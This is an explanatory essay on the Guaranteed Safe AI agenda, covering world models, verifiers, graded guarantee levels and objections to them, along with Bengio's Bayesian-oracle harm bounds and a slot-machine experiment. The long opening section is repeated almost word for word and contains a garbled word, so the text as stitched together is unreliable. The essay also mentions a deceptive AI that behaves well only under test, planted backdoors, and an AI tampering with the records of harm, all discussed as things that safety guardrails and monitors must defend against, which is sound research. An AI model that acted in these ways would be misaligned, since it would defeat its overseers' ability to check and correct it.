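# LawZero and the Guaranteed Safe AI agenda

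## The 2024 paper and its definition of guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a mathematical proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system will keep to a written standard of acceptable behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) introduced the name and brought several separate research programmes together under it. Its seventeen authors include David Dalrymple of ARIA, a UK government research funder, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT. At the Bletchley summit on AI safety in 2023, those four had discovered how much their plans had in common. Two large efforts have since come from this group: ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded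 in June 2025.

A guarantee of this kind always depends on a description of the world, and most arguments about GS AI are about how good that description can be.

### What testing cannot establish

Developers check a new model mainly by testing it and by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. If a red team finds a failure, the developer can fix it or halt the release, but the developer learns much less when the team finds nothing, because the model may still have failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose users got around its safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

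Tests can still support an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, the authors reason, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even that is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would cover a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly three million miles without a failure. A bigger problem is that the inference holds only while road conditions stay the same. Human drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars, and the earlier results would then be a poor guide to the car's safety in the new traffic. The problem is worse with advanced AI, since a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well only there, and since powerful AI will itself create situations that no test anticipated.

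"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues for using theory alongside testing and draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Even simple theory helps. If two detectors each miss at most one dangerous input in *n*, and they fail independently, then at most one dangerous input in *n*² gets past both. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, but a safety argument of this type at least makes the assumption explicit, so critics can challenge it.

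### The definition

A GS AI system needs three components besides the AI itself. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including uncertainty about those effects. The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Engineers have long used formal verification, in which a computer-checked mathematical proof shows that a system meets a written specification. These proofs usually relate a program's inputs to its outputs. The world model is meant to extend them to outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt.

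Definition 3.1 of the paper sets a condition for each component. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, if feasible by "overapproximating" them. An overapproximation includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot, so if it contains no bad outcomes, none can happen in reality.

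An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions from its past observations and actions. The world model is a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)),

which takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

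The world model uses a set of distributions to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed in probabilities, as with a die, while Knightian uncertainty is the kind for which nobody has defensible probabilities. The usual example of the second kind is human behaviour. It is probably not possible to build an accurate and readable model of a person, so the world model can instead list a range of ways in which people might behave, and the verifier must verify that the AI is safe under every one of them.

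The paper's definition of "guarantee" covers results of different strengths. One is a formal proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs. Another is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning a bound that the true probability never exceeds. The last is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right answer as computation increases. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's coauthors, acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this last form is weak. Nobody can fully trust the estimate at a given moment, she notes, because the search may have missed a whole region of possibilities, but it becomes more trustworthy with more computation.

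### How the paper grades each component

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide *if successfully implemented*, regardless of how easy or likely success is. The rows below do not correspond across columns, so level 4 for a world model is unrelated to level 4 for a verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
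| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can check against known science | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties | Randomised tests from templates |
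| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic, with neural components standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks on the system from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, each with a human audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every input given unlimited time |
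| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, with a search aimed at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | A proof at level 9 that people can read and check |

One system can mix levels. An engineer might use level 5 for a sensor and a much lower level for the people around it. Level 5 uses no world model and suits properties that should hold whatever the world is like.

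"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. But its Definition 3.1 also admits verifiers that give converging estimates, which are at levels 6 and 7. A system can therefore count as guaranteed safe with a verifier that the paper would not consider strong. Because the definition is this loose, readers need to know the verifier's level to judge a claim that a system is "guaranteed safe".

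### Four routes to a guarantee

The most ambitious plan in the family came a year earlier, in Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. The checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program together with a proof that it is safe, known as proof-carrying code, and trust only the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only such code. They would also fit drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories with secure devices that check a formal rule before permitting any physical action. They expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, which seem too messy inside to verify. Instead, AI tools would extract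 what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence) bases the claim in its subtitle on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The paper argues that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must be one that something can violate, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is right for a closed machine with a complete description, but the argument is weaker when the outside world is involved. A property that does not follow from the axioms fails in some world that fits them, but that world may not be ours, and a flaw can exist without any AI being able to find it.

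Dalrymple and colleagues put this plan's physics-based world models at level 4 and say the main obstacle is the immense computation needed to build and verify them.

Dalrymple's own plan, which ARIA took up, concentrates on a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets another AI's actions through only if they are shown to meet a specification, so nobody has to understand that AI. Ammann describes an arrangement that makes the gatekeeper's job easier, called the "black-box simplex architecture". A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, with a simple, conservative controller in reserve. At each step, the verifier checks only that the reserve controller could still return the system to safety. If two more steps with the capable controller would take the system beyond the point where the reserve could recover it, the reserve takes over at the next step. The proof has to look only a couple of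 steps ahead, but someone must still have established that the reserve controller can return the system to safety.

Russell has long argued for what he calls well-founded AI, made of parts whose meaning and behaviour engineers understand. The 2024 paper draws on his work mostly for specifications. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and an AI as two players who share one goal, which only the person knows. The AI does well only by learning from the person, so it has reason to accept correction. A verifier could then try to show that the AI is "provably beneficial" to the human player. This requires assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of behavioural data fit many different preferences. Russell seems to have grown less hopeful about the broader project. In October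 2026, The Information published an article headlined *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* and attributed that view to him.

Bengio's approach learns the world model from data instead of basing it on physics. A neural network estimates the Bayesian posterior P(*T* | *D*), the probability of each theory *T* given the data *D* and prior beliefs. Ordinary machine-learning models tend to make confident errors in unfamiliar situations. A system that considers many theories can detect when one of them predicts disaster, and Bengio hopes to use this to bound the probability of harm. Calculating the exact posterior would take too much computation, so the network approximates it, and more training should make the approximation more accurate. The paper rates this approach as level 2, or level 4 if the model passes additional checks, which are the difficult part.

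### When the world model is wrong

Each of these routes can produce a valid proof about a faulty world model. A footnote in the paper bounds the effect of such faults. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification relative to the model, then it satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

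For 1,000 steps and *e* = 0.001, the formula gives about 0.37, so even with a flawless proof and a world model that is right 99.9% of the time at every step, the assured probability of safety is below one half. With *e* = 0.000001, it rises to 0.999. These figures are lower bounds, since a mistake in the model need not lead to harm. The formula also assumes that the limit *e* holds at each step given that all has gone well so far. If *e* is only an average chance of error at each step, without that condition, the valid lower bound is 1 − *ne*, which is zero in the first case and still 0.999 in the second.

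The proof does not supply *e*, which has to come from evidence about the world, including the kind that testing provides. The framework was meant to get beyond this empirical question, but a smaller and more explicit version of it remains.

### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson questions whether the world can be modeled well enough, using the example of a machine that must refuse to make dangerous DNA. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading effort simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life. The starting data would be missing too. A multi-year project at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

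Ammann answers that safety does not require such precision. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect anyone, it is enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, and to reject any virus that might get in. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies because it overapproximates. This is a good reply to the demand for whole-body simulation, but a weaker guarantee against harmful DNA. Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell's genome, and a conservative model cannot rule out harm by routes it omits.

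Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's coauthor, narrows the claim further. In his comment on Ammann's post, he says that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. He says the idea was never to have an automatic system decide which sequences are safe. This guarantee is far more achievable, but it differs from the one in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro also signed. That paper describes an AI agent able to verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

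Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the complexity objection. They argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for that must be predictable enough for a good world model. I doubt this settles much, because a verifier has to cover every possible plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

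## The 2024 paper and its definition of guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee, either a mathematical proof or a bound on a probability, that it will keep to a written standard of acceptable behaviour. The name dates from May 2024, when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought several separate research programmes together under it. The seventeen authors include David Dalrymple of ARIA (a UK government research funder), Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT. At the Bletchley summit on AI safety the year before, those four had discovered how much their plans had in common. Two large efforts have since come from this group: ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded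 in June 2025.

Such a guarantee always depends on a description of the world, and most arguments about GS AI are about how good that description can be.

### What testing cannot establish

Developers check a new model mainly by testing it and by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. If a red team finds a failure, the developer can fix it or halt the release, but the developer learns much less when the team finds nothing, because the model may still have failures. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, whose users got around its safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. In an extreme case, someone could even plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

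Tests can still support an estimate of a system's failure rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of passing that test. Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly three million miles without an intervention. A bigger problem is that the inference holds only while road conditions stay the same. Human drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars, which would make the old miles poor evidence about the new traffic. The problem is worse with advanced AI, because a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well only there, and powerful AI will itself create situations that no tester anticipated.

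"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes using theory alongside testing, and cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Even simple theory helps. If two detectors each miss at most one dangerous input in *n*, and they fail independently, then both will miss the same input at most once in *n*². This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, but the assumption is explicit, so critics can challenge it.

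### The definition

A GS AI system needs three components besides the AI itself. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including uncertainty about those effects. The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Engineers have long used formal verification, which is computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Such proofs usually relate a program's inputs to its outputs. The world model is meant to extend them to outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt.

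Definition 3.1 of the paper attaches a condition to each component. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, if feasible by "overapproximating" them. An overapproximation includes everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that cannot, so if it contains no bad outcomes, none can really happen.

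An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions from its past observations and actions. The world model is a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)),

which takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over observations and states. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

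The model returns a set so that it can handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which can be expressed in probabilities, as with the roll of a die, and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody has defensible probabilities. Human behaviour is an example of the second kind. It is probably not possible to build a model of a person that is both accurate and readable, so the world model can instead list a range of ways people might behave, and the verifier must check that the AI is safe under every one of them.

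The definition of "guarantee" covers several kests of assurance. A formal proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs qualifies. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning one that the true probability never exceeds, also qualifies, as does an *estimate* of such a bound that converges on the right answer as the computation grows. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, one of the paper's coauthors, acknowledges that this last form is weak. Nobody can fully trust the estimate at a given moment, she notes, because the search may have missed a whole region of possibilities. The estimate only becomes more trustworthy with more computation.

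### How the authors grade each component

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide *if successfully implemented*, regardless of how easy or likely success is. Each column below is ranked separately, so level 4 for a world model does not correspond to level 4 for a verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
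| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can check against known science | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties | Randomised tests from templates |
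| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic, with neural components standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks on the system from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, each with a human audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every input given unlimited time |
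| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, with a search aimed at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | A proof at level 9 that people can read and check |

One system can mix levels. An engineer might model a sensor at level 5 and the people around it far lower down.

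*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. But its Definition 3.1 also admits converging estimates, which are at levels 6 and 7. A system can therefore count as guaranteed safe with a verifier too weak for what the paper calls a strong guarantee. Because the definition is this loose, it is worth checking which level of verifier was used when a system is described as "guaranteed safe".

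### Four routes to a guarantee

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), published a year earlier, sets out the most ambitious plan in the family. The plan relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and trust only the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would build hardware that runs only programs with such proofs, known as proof-carrying code. They would also fit drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories with secure devices that check a formal rule before permitting any physical action. They expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, which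 seem too messy inside to verify. Instead, AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

In their subtitle they call this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They base the argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is right for a closed machine with a complete description, but the argument is weaker once the outside world is involved. A property that does not follow from the axioms fails in *some* world that fits them, but that world may not be ours. A flaw can also exist without any AI being able to find it.

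Dalrymple and colleagues place this plan's physics-based world models at level 4 and say that a main obstacle is the immense computation needed to build and verify them.

Dalrymple's own plan, which ARIA took up, centres on a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets another AI's actions through only if a verifier can show that they meet a specification. Nobody then has to understand the other AI. Ammann describes an arrangement that makes the checking easier, called the "black-box simplex architecture". A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, with a simple, conservative one in reserve. At each step, the verifier checks only that the reserve controller could still restore safety. If two more steps with the capable controller would make that impossible, the reserve controller takes over at the next step. The proof has to cover only a couple of steps ahead, though somebody must still have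 established that the reserve controller can restore safety when it is relied on to do so.

Russell has long argued for what he calls well-founded AI, made of parts whose meaning and behaviour engineers understand. In the 2024 paper, his work serves mostly as a source of specifications. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and an AI as players with a shared goal that only the person knows. The AI does well only by learning from the person, so it has reason to accept correction. A verifier could then try to show that the AI is "provably beneficial" to the person. Doing so requires assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that most behavioural data, even in unlimited quantity, fits many different preferences. Russell may have grown less hopeful. In October 2026, an article in The Information, *Aligning AI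 With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, attributed the view in its headline to him.

Bengio's approach learns the world model from data instead of basing it on physics. A neural network estimates the Bayesian posterior P(*T* | *D*), the probability of each theory *T* that follows from combining prior beliefs with the data *D* by Bayes' rule. Many machine learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. A system that considers many theories can detect when one of them predicts disaster, and Bengio hopes to use this to bound the probability of harm. Computing the exact posterior usually takes too much computation, so the network approximates it, and more training should make the approximation more accurate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* rates this approach as level 2, or level 4 if the model passes additional checks, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

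### When the world model is wrong

Any of these routes can produce a valid proof about a faulty world model. A footnote in the paper gives a simple case. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification relative to the model, the policy satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

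For 1,000 steps and *e* = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of avoiding harm is only about 0.37, even if the proof is flawless and the world model is right 99.9% of the time at every step. With *e* = 0.000001, it rises to 0.999. These are lower bounds, since a mistake in the model need not lead to harm. The formula also assumes that the limit *e* applies at each step given that the model has made no mistake at earlier steps. Without that condition, the guaranteed probability is only 1 − *ne*, which is zero in the first case and still 0.999 in the second.

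Evidence about the world, including the kind that testing provides, has to supply *e*, because the proof does not. The empirical question that the authors hoped to get beyond therefore remains, in a smaller and more explicit form.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the world is too complex to model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gives the example of a machine that must refuse to make dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading effort simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

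Ammann answers that safety does not require such precision. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect anyone, it is enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, and to reject whatever might get in. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies because it overapproximates. This is a good reply to the demand for whole-body simulation, but a weaker guarantee against harmful DNA. Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell's genome, and a conservative model can guarantee safety only if it includes every route to harm.

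Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's coauthor, retreated further in a comment on Ammann's post, writing that nobody was proposing an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. That is far more achievable, but it is a different guarantee from one described in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro coauthored. That paper gives the example of an AI agent that can verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

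Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally in response that if the world is predictable enough for an AI to carry out complicated plans reliably, as the worst scenarios require, it must also be predictable enough for a good world model. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a verifier has to cover every plan an attacker could use, and the attacker needs only one that works.

A second worry is that proving something about a model doesn't prove it about the world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but, as Dickson points out, this proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Ammann accepts the premise and adds a monitor that compares what happens with the world model's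 predictions and switches to a cautious backup when the two diverge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was at the workshop where the paper took shape, replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This objection is a bit hasty, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks for that. However, the monitor helps only if it detects a mismatch before the damage occurs.

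Dickson also accuses GS AI proponents of promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected that a specification can contain probabilities, so they are promising a quantified risk. That is correct for the 2024 paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier talk of what is "provably impossible" is closer to what Dickson describes.

An older form of the worry concerns physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories are accurate in the domains that matter, and that the specification can require the system to stay inside them. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one sceptic offered to bet that known physics does not account for all everyday experience. The same commenter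 added that even if known physics does, nobody has come close to deriving how water freezes from quantum field theory without relying on observations of water. A level 4 world model needs a proof of every step in such a derivation.

Harm may be even harder to define. The paper's appendix says that an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have brought about a better one. Someone must still choose the default and assign a value to every outcome, and the paper calls applying this definition in a complex world model, "to put it mildly, a challenge". It recommends narrower specifications where possible, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens, and notes that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise their aims. A comment under Dickson's post illustrates how quickly the difficulty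 arises even in pure software. One can prove that a program behaves as intended, but proving that it never sends an innocent-looking sequence of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database server would require a specification covering every way the rest of the internet can break.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young regards such limits as fundamental and argues that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Omohundro answered an older argument of this type by saying that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems if they design theirs to be verifiable, and his answer also applies here.

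That answer leads to the complaint Hatfield-Dodds emphasizes most. He says advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when asked why it matters. Ammann says openly that power grids and supply chains are good candidates and chatbots are poor ones, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. Verified infrastructure would be valuable in itself and would leave a rogue AI fewer things to break, but it would not make a general-purpose assistant safe to talk to.

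### Who must show that the risk is low

Most of these objections do not undermine Russell's main demand, because it concerns who must prove safety. In a statement to the US Senate, Russell said developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. Tegmark similarly argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without such bounds are.

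In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell also argued that if society tolerates a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the tolerable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He said present systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Both ends of that range imply a current risk of about one in a thousand per year, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported a similar warning from him in February. He most recently restated his demand in a Guardian column of 17 June 2026. According to a summary by the news site AInauten, he wants licensing and minimum safety standards before companies build and release frontier systems, as with nuclear power, aircraft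 and buildings.

A threshold like this is a societal risk criterion in the sense of Definition 3.1. Testing alone cannot realistically show that a system meets it, because showing a yearly failure rate below one in 100 million with 95% confidence would take some 300 million failure-free years of operation. A proof relative to a world model could in principle do better. But if the system takes 1,000 steps in a year, the world model's error can be at most about one in 100 billion per step, by the formula in the footnote, and the developer would also need evidence that the error is that small.

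## From Bengio's bound on harm to LawZero, 2024 to 2025

Bengio copes with a possibly faulty world model by considering many theories at once. He described the idea in February 2024, three months before the GS AI paper, in the essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

### A cautious scientist

The essay attributes confident errors to ordinary training, which tends to settle on one explanation that fits the data because nothing in the training objective favours keeping the others. More data does not always fix this, because several causal models can fit even unlimited observations and still differ in what they predict would happen if someone intervened.

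Bengio would give each hypothesis a prior probability that shrinks with the length of its description, for instance in proportion to 2^(−*L*) for a hypothesis *L* bits long, and then update on the data. He argues that if an AI could keep track of every hypothesis that remained plausible, it could act with perfect safety by rejecting any action that any of them predicts would cause major harm. He assumes the correct hypothesis is among them, so the AI would reject any action for which that hypothesis predicts such harm.

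In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the list of plausible hypotheses. Including some implausible ones would only make the AI too careful. The serious danger is leaving out a plausible one, which is hard to notice because sampling from the network won't reveal what is missing. Bengio suggests searching more widely than the network's own guesses and making sure the list includes every theory in the scientific literature. The list would then lack only theories that humans have also missed. This is reassuring about known dangers, but less so about a superhuman agent that might find a way to cause harm that nobody has thought of.

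### The bound for independent data

In August 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* In the 2024 definition's terms, the world model is a distribution over theories, and the safety specification is a yes-or-no variable *H*, for harm. The paper is mainly about the verifier.

The paper compares the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is always at least as high as the correct member's. Since real theories are not equally credible, the rule also has to account for their posterior probabilities.

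Suppose the data *D* are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the true theory τ* is on the list with a prior above zero. For a proposed action in a given context *x*, the rule selects the "cautious" theory τ̃ that maximises

P(τ | *D*) × P(*H* = 1 | *x*, τ, *D*),

the product of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm it predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data,

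P(*H* = 1 | *x*, τ*, *D*) ≤ P(*H* = 1 | *x*, τ̃, *D*).

The true risk is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate. This is because, with independent data, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other. The cautious theory's posterior is then no higher than the true theory's, but the product of its posterior and its predicted probability of harm is at least as large, so it must predict at least as much harm.

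An example shows how this differs from averaging:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 0.05, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 0.1 would allow this one. The cautious rule instead uses theory B, which has the larger product, and blocks the action because B's own estimate of 0.5 is above the threshold.

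The August paper tests this rule, which differs from the one in the February essay. The essay compares the *product* with the threshold, and 0.05 would pass. A single product can never exceed the average, because it is one of the terms summed to get the average, so the essay's rule is more cautious than averaging only with a much lower threshold.

The theorem does not establish how much data is enough. Suppose theory A had a posterior of 0.99 and predicted harm with probability 0.05, while theory B had a posterior of 0.01 and predicted harm with probability 0.9. The rule would pick A and allow the action, even if B were true and the real probability of harm were 0.9. This would not contradict the theorem, which applies only once the true theory's posterior is well above the others, but the people relying on the guardrail could not tell that this condition had not yet been met.

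Caution also blocks actions that carry little risk. In the first example, if the posterior is well calibrated, theory A is true in nine out of ten such cases, so nine out of ten refusals block an action whose real risk is one in a thousand. The action would stay blocked until theory B's posterior fell to about 0.2%, when the average risk would also be about 0.2%, far below the 10% threshold. If the probability of harm under theory A were exactly zero, any posterior above zero for theory B could be enough to block the action.

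### The bound for dependent data

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its data are not independent draws, and the posterior may never converge on the true theory. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove only that, for any δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If A and B each started with a prior of 0.5, then setting δ to 0.05 gives at least a 95% chance that the posterior of whichever is true never drops below 0.025.

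It follows that the true risk is at most the largest product divided by (δ × the true theory's prior). In the first example, this bound is 0.05 / 0.025 = 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A second, more useful bound is the highest estimate of harm among a set of the more probable theories. The theories are ranked from most to least probable, and the set includes each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step, and the bound is valid. With α = 0.02, the set in the first example contains both theories, and the guardrail blocks the action. In the second example the set excludes theory B, but a true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling that low.

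Choosing α is difficult because it requires a lower limit on the prior of a theory nobody has identified. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005. Under the essay's prior, a theory 100 bits long has a prior of around 10^(−30), and α would have to be smaller still. The set of theories would then be so broad that it would likely include one that predicts disaster from almost anything.

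Keeping a broad set of theories does help with one problem. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when someone records it make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data can't tell them apart. With a small enough α, the set will very probably contain both. If the theory about when harm occurs counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

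### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, each with ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden vector of ten bits determines which features raise an arm's average payout, so there are 1,024 possible theories. Each payout also includes random noise. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so an agent seeking high payouts is drawn to the arms most likely to cause an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps and compared the two cautious rules with averaging and with a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true theory.

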